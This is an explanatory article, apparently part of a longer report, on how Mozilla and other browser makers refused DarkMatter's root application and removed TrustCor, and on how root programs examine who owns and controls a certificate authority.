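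Sleevi gave the logging no weight. Firefox did not check the logs at the time, so it would have accepted a DarkMatter certificate that was missing from them. Also, a log can expose a false certificate only after the CA has issued it, and only if the affected site's owner monitors the log.

DigiCert became responsible for DarkMatter's intermediates when it acquired QuoVadis, and it declined to revoke them on its own initiative. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert said the company never revoked a certificate on allegations alone, whoever made them, because doing so would let governments and public pressure take down unpopular sites. It would act on a formal request from a browser maker. This rule is sensible for ordinary website certificates but fits an intermediate less well, because its holder can endanger visitors to any other site.

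Matthew Hardeman, a software developer, made the most sustained case for DarkMatter. He argued that Mozilla could supervise it better as a root CA, which would answer to Mozilla directly, than as a subordinate of another CA. He also doubted that a company planning to spy would apply under its own name when it could use Emirati state money to secretly buy a small, struggling CA through intermediaries. This is a fair point about how easily a determined state could get around Mozilla, but a weak reason to admit DarkMatter, since a company that applies openly can still come under pressure from its owner or government later.

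Hardeman also worried that discretionary decisions by Mozilla would invite accusations of favoritism. Thayer answered that every decision to distrust a CA involves judgment, and that Mozilla would reject most applicants if it applied its criteria rigidly. He thereby conceded that Mozilla routinely forgives violations by the applicants it admits, which leaves room for the kind of bias DarkMatter complained of.

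When Thayer and Wilson gave their reasons for the decision, they relied on press reports about one company, and neither used Gaynor's argument about the UAE's government. Gaynor argued that American intelligence services answer to courts and elected leaders, while the Emirati services answer to an autocratic monarchy. Nick Lamb replied by citing the US Senate's report on torture by American officials, none of whom had gone to prison for it. He thought that Mozilla had to protect its users from both governments.

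### The missing bit

Seven minutes after Thayer opened the discussion, Corey Bonnell reported a technical fault in DarkMatter's certificates. The Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules that CAs and browser makers agree on, have required since September 30, 2016 that each certificate's serial number contain at least 64 bits from a secure random number generator.

An unpredictable serial number makes it much harder for an attacker to forge a certificate. A CA signs a short digest of each certificate, and an attacker who could predict the whole text of a harmless certificate, including its serial number, might prepare a malicious one with the same digest. The CA's signature on the first would then also be valid for the second.

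Bonnell looked at the 23 certificates listed in DarkMatter's application, and the first of the 64 bits was zero in all of them. A random bit is zero half the time, so if DarkMatter had followed the rule, the chance of this would have been 1 in 2²³, or 1 in 8,388,608. Two days later he had checked all 235 DarkMatter certificates he found in the public logs for the period since the rule took effect, and the first bit was zero in all of those too.

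DarkMatter's serial numbers had the equivalent of 63 random bits instead of 64 for an innocent reason. Certificates store the serial number in a format where a leading 1 bit marks a negative number, and serial numbers must be positive. DarkMatter used a common program called EJBCA, which generated 64 random bits and, if the result was negative, discarded it and tried again. Half of the possible numbers could therefore never occur, which left 2⁶³ possibilities instead of 2⁶⁴.

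Rea at first insisted that DarkMatter complied, because each serial number consisted of 64 bits from a random number generator. Matt Palmer replied that, by that reasoning, a CA could comply by drawing numbers until it got one exactly one higher than its last serial number. Those 64 bits would also have come from the generator, but anyone could predict them. Rea conceded on February 27, after Sleevi produced the 2016 discussions in which the rule's drafters had considered the point. DarkMatter stopped issuing public website certificates until it fixed the setting, and by March 5 Rea reported that it had replaced all the affected certificates.

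Engineers at other CAs read the exchange and checked their own certificates. Any CA that ran EJBCA with its default settings had the same fault, as Fotis Loukos of the CA SSL.com explained in the company's *FAQ*. The numbers were far larger than DarkMatter's:

- Apple had issued 877,253 faulty website certificates and 2,225 for email, according to Apple's *DigiCert* (2019).
- GoDaddy first estimated 1.8 million and then corrected this to 285,936, of which 12,152 were still in use, as The Register's *Open-source 64-ish-bit serial number gen snafu sparks TLS security cert revoke runaround* (2019) reported.
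- Google gave no total. The Register reported that the fault affected every certificate that one of Google's intermediates had issued between September 30, 2016, and February 28, 2019.

Caudill (2019), in *TLS*, put the total at two million or more, but based this on GoDaddy's first estimate. The corrected figures for Apple and GoDaddy add up to about 1.16 million website certificates, not counting Google's.

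Apple's checking software had flagged the serial numbers, but in April 2017 staff switched the alerts off because they took them for a mistake. The software tested certificates one at a time, and it is not unusual for a single serial number to start with a zero. The pattern appears only across many certificates, which is how Bonnell found it. Apple rated the security risk as low and took until July 10 to revoke the last of the faulty certificates, although the rules allowed five days. DarkMatter was much quicker, but it had only a few hundred to replace.

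People examined DarkMatter's certificates closely because they distrusted the company, and they found a real violation in the serial numbers that its auditors had missed. The problem seemed particular to DarkMatter for a few days, until some of the most respected companies in the business turned out to have committed the same violation on a vastly larger scale. Their violations had gone unnoticed because nobody suspected them. A fault in a distrusted CA is therefore weak evidence that the distrust is justified until someone has checked other CAs for the same fault. Thayer wrote that such issues would matter in judging an application for roots but were not serious enough to start an investigation into removing a CA, and he left them out of his reasons for refusing DarkMatter.

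Critics had a better case against how DarkMatter handled its mistakes. On March 5 DarkMatter counted only two compliance problems in three years: the serial numbers and a pair of certificates with incorrectly listed domain names. Rudenberg pointed to a third, a certificate for a domain that could not exist. He also noted that DarkMatter had not answered Mozilla's request for a report on the incorrectly listed names.

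### Two companies and one owner

DarkMatter's main defense against the hacking reports was that its certificate business was a separate company. It promised that the business, once renamed, would have no connection with the DarkMatter group. But it also disclosed that Faisal Al Bannai was the group's sole ultimate owner, and later confirmed that he also controlled DigitalTrust, the certificate company. Thayer concluded that the two companies could not be relied on to act independently, whatever their names and legal structure.

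Rea's own description of the company also counts against the separation, although Thayer did not quote it in his recommendation. In February, Rea had called the certificate business one of several "business units" of DarkMatter and said that other units, which did defensive security work, helped to protect it. This description made it hard for an outsider to tell the businesses apart.

Hardeman also gave little weight to legal separation, which he called paperwork. He put more trust in the owner's greed, reasoning that an owner will not let one of his businesses destroy the value of another. That incentive works only if the certificate business is worth a lot to him. By Bonnell's count, DarkMatter had issued 235 logged certificates in more than two years, some for its own infrastructure, so it had few customers to lose. A contract with the Emirati government could easily have been worth more.

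### The appeal

DigitalTrust's *APPEAL TO MOZILLA FOUNDATION BOARD OF DIRECTORS* (2019) is dated July 16, the day Wilson agreed with Thayer. The appeal went to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders, which handles such disputes instead of Mozilla's board. Rescorla announced on February 24, 2020, that the committee had denied it.

The committee would overrule Thayer only if he had been clearly wrong or the process had been substantially flawed. It found that he could reasonably believe the reports and could reasonably see a risk to users if they were true. DarkMatter had denied the reports, but the committee found it was not unreasonable for Thayer to believe reputable news organizations instead. The committee therefore never ruled on whether DarkMatter had hacked anyone. It then considered DigitalTrust's six grounds.

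DigitalTrust first alleged a conflict of interest. It argued that Mozilla's commercial arm earned about 93 to 94 percent of its revenue from search engine companies, two of which ran root stores and had a stake in the certificate market. Employees of other CAs had also taken part in the discussion. The committee replied that participants did not have to declare their interests because they only give advice and Thayer decides. It also found the alleged financial motive tenuous. Google would gain little by keeping out one more CA, since the market already had many, including Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free.

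The second ground was procedural bias. When Thayer opened the discussion, he mentioned CAs that Mozilla had punished for issuing interception certificates, and DigitalTrust saw this as an insinuation. The committee disagreed, saying the paragraph properly framed the question because it explained why Thayer was considering distrust and invited comment. It added that the discussion exists to inform the person who decides, who need not be an impartial arbiter of it. This is candid, but it will not reassure an applicant who expects a neutral judge. Gabriel had complained in March that two senior Mozilla employees had told Reuters about their worries over DarkMatter while the discussion was still going on. The committee's reply on bias did not address those interviews.

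DigitalTrust's third complaint was that Thayer had abused his discretion by ignoring relevant facts and exaggerating the risk. The committee referred to its earlier reasoning and found that he had stayed within his discretion.

The fourth ground was discrimination. DigitalTrust cited its audits and logged certificates, and argued that Mozilla was questioning the UAE's right to run its own CAs. The committee replied that a CA has to pass its audits, but passing them does not entitle it to a place in the root store. It added that Mozilla's policy exists to benefit users and gives no country a right to its own root. The committee would have been concerned if Emirati citizens could not get certificates, but they could.

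DigitalTrust's fifth ground was that Thayer had made a legal error. It argued that a corporation is legally separate from its shareholders, and that if a common owner were enough to make two companies one, the Mozilla Foundation and the Mozilla Corporation could not act independently either. It said that it had never been a subsidiary of DarkMatter and that both belonged to a parent company, Dark Matter Investments. The committee answered that this confused a legal standard with a practical one. Mozilla had to decide whether misconduct by one company gives reason to worry about its sister company, and the committee thought Thayer could reasonably conclude that it did, given this ownership.

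This distinction is sound because courts separate companies from their owners largely to decide who has to pay a debt, and that separation does not stop an owner from giving the same order to two companies it owns. But DigitalTrust had also named Google and Sectigo as CAs with complicated ownership whose independence Thayer had not questioned, and the committee did not respond to that comparison.

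The last ground was that Mozilla had broken antitrust law. The committee considered itself the wrong body to judge this and did not take it up.

### An offer without the keys

Thayer, Wilson and the committee all said DigitalTrust could still become a "managed" subordinate CA. An established CA holds a managed subordinate's private keys and checks that each applicant controls the domain. The subordinate can put its name on the certificates and deal with customers, but it cannot sign anything itself, so it would have to deceive or corrupt the established CA to obtain a false certificate.

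Such arrangements are common. Wilson said there were more than 3,000 subordinate CA certificates under Mozilla's roots and that most of the subordinates were managed. In Thayer's discussion, Rob Stradling said that the CA Sectigo runs the software company cPanel's intermediates entirely and that nobody at cPanel has the keys. QuoVadis hosted and operated DarkMatter's intermediates in much the same way until November 2017, so Mozilla was in effect offering DarkMatter a return to its earlier position.

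DigitalTrust objected that the UAE would have to rely on another country or company to protect its citizens, and that newcomers would pay a premium without getting control. This is a real loss for a government that wants to issue certificates even if relations with foreign suppliers break down. But Mozilla intended the offer to withhold control, so that Emirati websites could have certificates with a local name without Firefox users having to trust Al Bannai with a signing key. Thayer also warned that Mozilla would treat any attempt to get around the decision, such as buying another CA or using a shell company, as a violation of it.

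### Later developments

Google also blocked DarkMatter's certificates in Chrome and Android in the summer of 2019, so sites that used them no longer loaded normally there.

In September 2021 the US Justice Department announced an agreement with Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, three former American intelligence and military operatives. The department had charged them with breaking export-control and computer-fraud laws by providing hacking services to the Emirati government. They agreed to pay more than $1.68 million, and the department agreed to defer their prosecution. It did not name the Emirati company where they had been managers, but press reports identified it as DarkMatter. The agreement considerably strengthens the hacking reports that Mozilla had believed, but it concerned break-ins to devices and accounts and is not evidence that DarkMatter ever forged a certificate.

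Loujain al-Hathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, sued DarkMatter and the same three men in a federal court in Oregon that December, alleging that they had hacked her iPhone. In March 2023 the court dismissed her suit because it lacked jurisdiction over the defendants, without deciding whether the hacking had happened. It allowed her to amend the complaint, which she did two months later.

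## How did TrustCor lose its place in browsers in 2022?

TrustCor was a small CA, registered in Panama, that all the major browsers trusted. It lost their trust after two university researchers found that it had shared officers with Measurement Systems, a company that put spyware into Android apps. Nobody found a false TrustCor certificate, but TrustCor gave contradictory accounts of its owners and could not persuade Mozilla or Google that it was independent of Measurement Systems. Browsers already trusted TrustCor when outsiders began to ask who owned it, whereas DarkMatter had at least disclosed its owner while Mozilla was still considering its application.

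### From a phone app to a certificate authority

The researchers were Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley. They also run AppCensus, a company that tests what data phone apps collect. According to AppCensus' *The Curious Case of Coulus Coelib* (2022), the two noticed that an app called WiFi Mouse was sending their router's hardware address to a server they did not recognize. A router's address reveals roughly where a phone is, and the app did not have permission to access the phone's location.

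The cause was a software development kit (SDK), a component that developers build into apps. Depending on the app, the SDK collected the phone's number, its owner's email address, the phone's exact location and whatever the user had last copied, which could be a password. AppCensus confirmed that 11 apps contained the SDK, with at least 46 million listed installations in total. Four of the apps were for Muslim prayer or Quran recitation. The researchers told Google in October 2021, and Google removed the apps from its store.

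Whoever wrote the SDK had tried to hide it by encrypting the text inside the code, so a search for the server's name found nothing. None of the privacy policies the researchers checked seemed to mention the SDK. They finally identified its maker from a link in a developers' help forum, which led to installation instructions from Measurement Systems, a company in Panama. The company paid developers to include the SDK and claimed to have paid out more than $2 million.

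Domain registration records listed Vostrom Holdings, a Virginia company, as the owner of Measurement Systems' website. AppCensus published a list of 52 domains that Vostrom had registered, including trustcor.co, which redirected visitors to TrustCor's own site. Reardon (2022), in *concerns about Trustcor*, reported that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had registered in Panama a month apart, with identical officers. As far as he could tell, these officers served only three companies, unlike some agents in Panama, who lend their names to so many companies that a match would be meaningless.

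Egelman added that the only readable copy of the SDK's code the researchers had ever seen was in a test version of MsgSafe, TrustCor's encrypted email app, which TrustCor had announced in late 2017. In every other app, the code was obfuscated, or scrambled to make it hard for outsiders to read.

Neither TrustCor's yearly audits nor any root program had uncovered any of this. The University of Calgary (2022) reported that the two researchers' work prompted the Washington Post to investigate and that they shared their findings with Mozilla, Google and Apple. The researchers were studying phone apps and found TrustCor only because its name was on a list of domains. That list had been public since April 2022, seven months before the Post published its report on November 8 and Reardon wrote to Mozilla's policy mailing list.

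### The link to Packet Forensics

Reardon and reporters at the Wall Street Journal had found that Vostrom did business as Packet Forensics, the American firm whose interception device had helped persuade Soghoian and Stamm in 2010 that governments could use false certificates. The firm had sold interception services to US government agencies for more than a decade, according to the Post's report, which Schneier quotes in *An Untrustworthy TLS Certificate in Browsers* (2022). The Stars and Stripes reprint of the report, *Company with government ties plays key internet role* (2022), adds that the firm was four months into a $4.6 million Pentagon contract for data processing and hosting.

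TrustCor's connection to Packet Forensics alarmed people because Packet Forensics sold interception machines, and a cooperating CA could have supplied the false certificates to use with them. Nobody showed that the two companies had ever worked together in this way.

Raymond Saulino registered a Virginia branch of Measurement Systems, and a man with nearly the same name and the same home address was an officer of Packet Forensics International. One of the officers that TrustCor shared with Measurement Systems was a company, Frigate Bay. Shortly after the Wall Street Journal reported on the spyware in April 2022, a Raymond Saulino filed papers in Wyoming as the manager of Frigate Bay Holdings.

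The other man is Rodney Joffe, who created DecoyMail, the email service from which TrustCor developed MsgSafe. He also filed Packet Forensics' original registration, and a 2021 filing still named him as a manager there. The domain decoymail.com belonged to Vostrom in 2014 and to TrustCor in 2015.

These links are not equally well established:

| Reported link | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement Systems distributed the spyware | Documented | AppCensus tested the apps, and Google removed them. |
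| Vostrom registered domains for both Measurement Systems and TrustCor | Documented | The domain register. TrustCor offered an innocent explanation. |
| TrustCor and Measurement Systems had the same officers | Documented, later admitted for the past | The Panamanian company register. TrustCor said that the common investors had dissolved their funds by mid-2021. |
| MsgSafe's test app contained the spyware | Admitted | TrustCor blamed a contract developer. |
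| MsgSafe came from a service created by a Packet Forensics manager | Purchase admitted, Joffe's role documented | TrustCor confirmed that it had bought DecoyMail. Reardon cited company filings for Joffe. |
| Saulino managed a company that owned TrustCor | Disputed | TrustCor said that the American Frigate Bay was a different company with a similar name. |
| Packet Forensics or a US agency controlled TrustCor's CA or used its certificates | Unproven | Nobody produced evidence of it. |

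Some evidence supports TrustCor's answer about Frigate Bay. TrustCor said that somebody had created the American companies about seven years after its own founding in 2013, and the Wyoming company's registration number does begin with 2020. Reardon acknowledged that there might be two Raymond Saulinos. But the only reason TrustCor could suggest for setting up a company under the name of one of its little-known shareholders was that somebody might have wanted information about its insurance.

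### What the browser makers asked

Kathleen Wilson replied for Mozilla about two hours after Reardon's post. Mozilla (2022) gave TrustCor until November 22 to explain how it was related to Measurement Systems and Packet Forensics, why the companies had the same officers, and how the readable copy of the spyware got into MsgSafe. Mozilla also asked for the auditor's qualifications and TrustCor's own assessment of the risks and benefits of keeping it in Firefox.

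Before TrustCor answered, Wilson said that it could stay if it showed that the accusations had no merit. If the concerns proved well founded, Mozilla would phase TrustCor out even if it had never misused a certificate, and would remove it faster if it had. This was stricter than Mozilla's position in 2010, when it had demanded evidence of a false certificate before it would act against CNNIC.

The next day Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team asked about TrustCor's auditor, Princeton Audit Group. According to the browser makers' shared database, the firm audited no other publicly trusted CA. In its reports, the firm placed TrustCor's operations in Toronto, but it was licensed to do such audits only in the United States. The auditor's statement did not mention that TrustCor's data centers were in Phoenix, Arizona.

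TrustCor replied that it had picked the firm from the official list of licensed auditors and kept it because changing auditors costs money. That is a fair answer, since the browser makers accepted that list. TrustCor also explained that its reports had to name every place where relevant work was done, and that its staff in Canada checked applicants and stored backups. It said the omission of Phoenix was a clerical error that the auditor would correct. The error was still serious, because readers of the auditor's statement could not tell whether the auditor had inspected the place where TrustCor kept its equipment.

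Clint Wilson of Apple pointed out on November 11 that TrustCor's listed address in Canada appeared to be a row of shops, including a UPS Store, and that TrustCor had stopped operating in Ontario at the end of 2016. TrustCor confirmed that it had given up its Canadian office and registration while its staff worked from home. It offered to write "Address" instead of "Headquarters" in future documents.

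Some of the questions concerned TrustCor's honesty in its other business. Reardon had found that TrustCor's co-founder, Wylie Swanson, had registered protonmails.com, tutanoto.com and hushemail.net, which imitate the names of rival email services, and that these sites sent visitors to MsgSafe. TrustCor said that this was cheap advertising, that it had stopped in 2016, and that visitors could see where they had landed. Dickson also cited a 2018 ruling that TrustCor had held bfgoodrichpromotions.net, a domain using a tire maker's name, in bad faith. TrustCor said that a MsgSafe customer had registered the domain and that its support staff had been too busy to respond. Neither episode involved certificates, but the imitation domains reflected badly on TrustCor, even if visitors soon realized where they were, because a CA exists largely to protect people from sites that pretend to be other sites.

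Dickson's team also found that most of TrustCor's website certificates were for eight domains, including ddns.net and servebeer.com. Filippo Valsorda, another participant, noticed that all eight belonged to one company, which gives people a fixed web address for devices at home, such as cameras. TrustCor argued that other CAs had neglected these users. Even so, Mozilla would be weighing the risk to all Firefox users against a benefit that went mainly to one company's customers.

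### TrustCor's defense

Rachel McPherson, TrustCor's vice president of operations, answered for the company, and her best argument was its record. Reardon had written that he had no evidence that TrustCor was anything but a diligent and competent CA. Google's team had studied TrustCor's website certificates and found no misissuance and no clear violation of the Baseline Requirements. A participant who had worked with TrustCor on network security rules for CAs praised one of its representatives for contributing to that work, and added that TrustCor had handled its four earlier incidents as the community expected.

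Reardon had checked the Certificate Transparency logs, but these contain website certificates, and he knew of no comparable public record for the email certificates that TrustCor also issued. Firefox also still accepted website certificates that were missing from the logs, as MetaFilter's *TrustCor Systems* (2022) pointed out. TrustCor could hardly have proved that it had never issued a false certificate outside the logs, but there was no sign that it had.

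Second, McPherson argued that the email business and the CA were separate. MsgSafe ran in Curaçao and the CA in Arizona, each with its own equipment, network and developers. She wrote that a contract developer had put the spyware into MsgSafe's test app without permission and had never had access to the CA's systems. TrustCor had never released the finished app, and fewer than one in a thousand MsgSafe users could have downloaded the test version. If all of this is true, the spyware never had access to the CA's keys.

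Her defense on ownership was more ambitious. Since 2013, she said, an "exclusion agreement" had barred TrustCor's shareholders from any access to the CA or control over it. It therefore did not matter who the shareholders were, and she wrote that this would hold even if the owner were the devil. No rule required a CA to list its owners, and its owners' owners, all the way up. She also objected to the researchers' reasoning. If an investor's stake in two companies makes them affiliates, and the link then extends to whatever those companies invest in, most businesses would be affiliated with something disreputable. (She later complained that CAs owned by governments and defense companies had kept their places.)

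The objection about investors is weak because TrustCor and Measurement Systems shared more than a fund with stakes in both. They had the same officers and had registered a month apart, and Measurement Systems' spyware had turned up in an app made by TrustCor. If a rogue developer put it there, it would have to be a coincidence that he chose the product of a company with the same investors as his employer.

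The exclusion agreement was also weaker than it sounded. As McPherson described it, the agreement kept everyone except TrustCor's authorized officials and employees away from the CA. Ian Abramowitz, a founder who had died earlier in 2022, was TrustCor's chief financial officer and had signed documents for both holding companies that owned it. McPherson counted him among the company's Canadian employees and named him as the one investor who had not been passive. The agreement therefore did not exclude the owners' representative. The public could not read the agreement, and Firefox users could not enforce it.

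McPherson may well have been right that the rules did not require CAs to name their ultimate owners. But Mozilla had now asked TrustCor directly, and citing the lack of a general requirement did not answer its question.

### Why the answers cost TrustCor trust

McPherson first replied on November 8, within hours of Reardon's post, writing that TrustCor "for certain" had no officers in common with the other companies. But on November 18 she acknowledged that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had had a group of investors in common, and she attributed the shared officers to those investors spreading their money across several companies.

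She also wrote on November 8 that TrustCor's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own it, had not changed in seven years. She later said that the founders had handed the company over to its employees in 2021 and that she was now the largest shareholder. Abramowitz's illness and death had left the paperwork unfinished, which might explain some of the confusion, but it is hard to see how she could have overlooked a transfer that made her the main owner.

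McPherson also changed her explanation of the domain. In her first reply, she said an outsider had held a lookalike domain, apparently trustcor.co, until TrustCor took legal action, asserted its trademarks and forced him to sell. In her second, she said TrustCor's own email software had registered such domains through an account that still belonged to a business contact, a former shareholder of DecoyMail.

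A charitable reading is that McPherson learned the facts as she went along. She had said in her first reply that the public records did not match her files and that she would look into it, and the founder who could have explained the records was dead. In that case, the person in charge of a CA trusted by all the major browsers did not know who had owned it and could not have assured anyone that the owners were harmless.

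Watson Ladd, a participant in the discussion, responded to McPherson's answers the day she posted them. He asked how TrustCor could have shared investors with Measurement Systems but never shared an owner with a defense company. He also asked for a list of shareholders, a copy of the exclusion agreement and details of TrustCor's past dealings with Vostrom. He noted that most companies can say who owns their shares, and that 2021 was only a year earlier. McPherson gave Mozilla some documents privately but did not publish a full list of owners. She answered most questions about Vostrom, Saulino and Packet Forensics by saying that TrustCor could not comment on other companies.

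Meanwhile, Egelman had examined the readable copy of the spyware more closely. In other apps, the spyware sent its data to Measurement Systems' server. Somebody had customized this copy for MsgSafe by replacing that server's address with one at MsgSafe, an1.msgsafe.io, and building in a certificate for it.

TrustCor recovered a backup of the server and reported that the contract developer had set the machine up to forward the data elsewhere. It accused the researchers of wrongly suggesting that TrustCor had received the data. McPherson also pointed out that the built-in certificate did not come from TrustCor's CA, which she took as evidence that the CA was not involved. That inference is reasonable, but her explanation confirmed that users' data had passed through a TrustCor machine on its way to a third party, and that TrustCor had not noticed for years.

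Her tone did not help. She asked several critics whether they represented a CA or a browser maker, raised the possibility of lawsuits, and pasted the same long paragraphs into many of her answers, saying that people had advised her to repeat the context. TechTarget's *Mozilla, Microsoft drop Trustcor as root certificate authority* describes an angry open letter in which she attacked the Post's article. Her conduct was not evidence of spying, but it showed how TrustCor responded to hard questions, which matters to a root program because it depends on CAs to report their own mistakes promptly and accurately.

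### Mozilla's decision

On November 30 Wilson announced that Mozilla would phase TrustCor out. Mozilla based this on facts that it said nobody had disputed:

- Measurement Systems had distributed malware to Android users.
- The same person, McPherson, ran both TrustCor's CA and MsgSafe from day to day, and MsgSafe relied on the CA for email certificates.
- MsgSafe's test app had contained an early, readable version of the malware.
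- TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared officers until 2021 or later.
- Abramowitz had been TrustCor's chief financial officer and an officer of the companies that owned both TrustCor and Measurement Systems.
- A developer hired by TrustCor had had access to the malware's source code and could change MsgSafe's app and servers.
- There was no evidence that TrustCor had misissued any website or email certificate.

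Most of these points rest on TrustCor's own statements or on documents it had supplied. The point about source code is overstated, because Egelman had found a readable copy of the finished program, which a developer could have received from Measurement Systems without seeing the source code.

Packet Forensics does not appear on the list. Mozilla also mentioned suggested links that nobody had fully proved or refuted, such as that Ryan Abramowitz might once have been chief executive of both TrustCor and Measurement Systems. The press had focused mostly on the Pentagon contract and the interception devices, but Mozilla's decision did not depend on them. Mozilla considered it unacceptable for a CA to be closely tied, through ownership and operation, to a company that distributes malware, whoever that company's customers were. This made the decision easier to defend than one based on the disputed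 identity of Frigate Bay.

The case against TrustCor was stronger than the one against DarkMatter in one respect, because TrustCor had confirmed most of the important facts itself. With DarkMatter, Mozilla had to decide whether to believe news reports that the company denied. But those reports described a company that hacked activists for a government. Measurement Systems had collected data on a huge scale, but nobody established who ultimately received it or what they did with it.

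Mozilla then weighed the risk against the benefit to users, as it had with DarkMatter. It would not normally have judged a CA's other products, but TrustCor had based much of its case for staying on the value of MsgSafe, so Mozilla considered MsgSafe and found little value in it. The app had carried malware. The service also advertised end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message, but its web version sent messages to MsgSafe's servers in readable form. Reardon found this by recording the traffic between his browser and MsgSafe. McPherson replied that users could upload their own keys and that rival services worked much the same way, but this did not help users who relied on the ordinary web version.

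Mozilla offered TrustCor the same way to return that it had offered DarkMatter, as a managed subordinate of another CA. But it forbade other CAs from signing TrustCor's existing roots, which would have made Firefox trust TrustCor's certificates again.

### Different cutoffs

Mozilla set its cutoff at November 30, 2022. Firefox would reject any TrustCor certificate with a later start date but keep accepting older ones until they expired, after which Mozilla would remove the roots. The same cutoff applied to email certificates. Like CNNIC, TrustCor set the start dates itself, so Mozilla warned that it would remove the roots sooner if TrustCor backdated any certificates.

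IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022) reported on December 2 that Microsoft's Edge would not accept new TrustCor certificates either. According to McPherson, Microsoft chose an earlier date, November 1, and gave TrustCor no warning. That date was a week before the Post's article and Reardon's message.

McPherson said that more than 1,200 customers had bought website certificates between Microsoft's cutoff of November 1 and Mozilla's later one. Firefox still trusted these certificates, but Microsoft's software did not. Customers who bought in the first week of November could not have known that anything was wrong. McPherson asked Microsoft to adopt Mozilla's date for the affected customers' sake. Neither cutoff affected certificates bought before November 1.

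Google acted later but more strictly. Its Chrome team wrote that the discussion had not shown why TrustCor still deserved trust, and that it had lost confidence in the company. Chrome 111, due around March 7, 2023, would reject every TrustCor certificate regardless of its date, so backdating would not get around the ban. Older versions that could still receive updates to their lists would do the same. Website owners had about three months to find another CA. After that, whatever Microsoft decided, McPherson's 1,200 customers would have to replace their certificates or Chrome users would see a warning.

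Apple said on November 11 that the accumulated observations raised reasonable doubt about TrustCor's fitness to be a CA. Unlike Mozilla and Google, it did not announce a cutoff in the public discussion.

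## How do root programs judge who stands behind an authority?

Root programs ask a CA much more about its keys, procedures and auditor than about its owners. Mozilla's list of what an application must contain does not mention shareholders. Ownership comes up mostly when a CA changes hands or when somebody asks about it in public discussion. In early 2023, soon after deciding to phase out TrustCor, Mozilla wrote down which ties it considers unacceptable, but it cannot act on a tie until somebody discovers it.

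### From application to decision

A CA that wants to join Mozilla's root store first supplies data and audit reports. Mozilla checks them and reviews the CA's practice statement, and then the public discusses the application before Mozilla decides. Ben Wilson (2026) counted 30 requests in March 2026 in *Mozilla News*. In 25 of them, the CA was still supplying information or Mozilla was still verifying it, and one was in public discussion.

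The data go into the Common CA Database (CCADB), which the root programs share. CCADB (2026) misleadingly defines the "CA Owner" as the organization named in the CA's certificate or, if different, the organization that holds the key. By this definition, TrustCor was the owner of its own CA. A CA has to give the names and email addresses of its contacts, but the database's policy does not require it to disclose shareholders, parent companies or ties to a government.

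The database is more thorough about subordinate CAs. A CA must disclose each one within seven days of signing its certificate. The CA must also name the organization behind the subordinate, unless the CA itself holds the key and checks who controls the domains. Root programs can therefore look up who holds signing power below a root, but not who owns the company that runs the root.

Mozilla asks applicants for their certificates, their practice statement, an auditor's report on how they generated the root key, unbroken audit reports since then, and evidence that they can issue website certificates automatically. Applicants also write a Value Statement. Ben Wilson's *Reflections on 2025 and Areas of Focus for 2026* (2025) lists reviewing these statements among Mozilla's tasks for the coming year. Apple asks its own questions, and IdenTrust (2025), an American CA, answered one about how it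 makes sure that it reports compliance incidents promptly and openly.

The audit reports must state which places the auditor did and did not inspect, and the auditor must have permission to do audits in the country where it works. Browser makers had questioned TrustCor on both points. The auditor must also explain what makes it independent of the CA, but the database's rules do not require the auditor to find out whether anyone else controls the CA.

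Mozilla then reads the practice statement. From July 2027, the statement must make clear which legal entity is responsible for the CA's practices. CAs will also have to replace vague words such as "promptly" with definite limits where they reasonably can. However, the legal entity can be a shell company, so its name may reveal little about who controls the CA.

Practice statements have sometimes addressed government pressure. Mozilla's old notes on government CAs mention requests that some CAs address whether someone could compel them to issue a false certificate. Such assurances are weak protection, since a CA under that pressure would have good reason to give a reassuring answer.

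Ownership gets the most attention in the public discussion. Purushothaman and colleagues noted that a government's record on human rights, domestic surveillance, free speech and foreign policy can affect its chances of being accepted by Mozilla. Mozilla has recorded recurring worries about government CAs, such as spying and interference with citizens' online activity. The discussion's usefulness depends on who takes part, and most of CNNIC's critics arrived only after the discussion of its application had ended.

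Mozilla appoints a small group to make the decision. Under its policy, they must judge the risk to "typical users", and they may refuse any CA without explaining why, so Mozilla doesn't need a rule about ownership to reject a CA because of its owners. They may also remove a root "at any time and for any reason", although Mozilla promises to publicize a removal if the CA broke Mozilla's policy. A CA can appeal to the committee of Firefox's technical leaders that heard DigitalTrust's case.

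### How the other programs differ

Google requires that a CA's value to Chrome users exceed the risk of keeping it. Google measures that value mainly by how many certificates the CA issues, how many are valid on the web, and how often Chrome relies on them. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* focus on audits and technical rules. In an older version, Microsoft reserved the right to refuse a CA "for any reason or no reason at all".

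In 2022 Purushothaman and colleagues found that Apple published the least about how it chose CAs. Apple has since moved its policy to GitHub, where the public can follow changes to it. Apple (2026) also told CAs that two things count in favor of any request, neither of them about ownership: a clear intention to limit the number of roots per CA, and a practice statement that measurably meets the requirements.

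Microsoft limits which domains government CAs may certify. This can greatly reduce the harm such a CA does, but only if Microsoft knows it is a government CA. A private company that secretly works for a government would not face the limit.

The programs agree more closely about outsiders who run subordinate CAs. Google requires a CA to get its approval before signing a certificate for such an outsider, and Apple proposed the same rule in a draft policy in March 2026. Mozilla also requires approval, unless it has already approved the outsider for the same kind of certificate or the certificate has strict technical limits. Microsoft requires the CA either to disclose these subordinates and have them audited or to limit the domains they can certify.

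Approval by one root program does not carry over to another. Mozilla's March 2026 list shows JPRS as a recently approved external subordinate, but Google still objected to JPRS's intermediates in the SECOM case that August.

### When a CA changes hands

Microsoft wants 120 days' notice before a CA transfers ownership of a root to another person or company. Read literally, this rule might not cover a sale of shares in a company that keeps its roots. Google wants at least 30 days' notice of a sale or change of control and can make the CA apply again. Google's rule applies only "where permissible by law", so a CA whose government had secretly ordered it to hand over control might not have to tell Google.

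A CA must notify Mozilla before its ownership or control changes, though Mozilla doesn't specify how many days ahead. The CA must not assume that the buyer inherits its trusted status. Under version 3.1 of its policy, in force since July 1, 2026, Mozilla considers whether the audited systems, controls and staff will stay in place, and whether the buyer has experience running a trusted CA. It may also consider changes in ownership, controlling interest and governance.

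If Mozilla finds that a sale adds risk, it must hold a public discussion; otherwise the discussion is optional. Mozilla can impose conditions or remove the roots, and the CA must stop issuing certificates while Mozilla has unresolved concerns.

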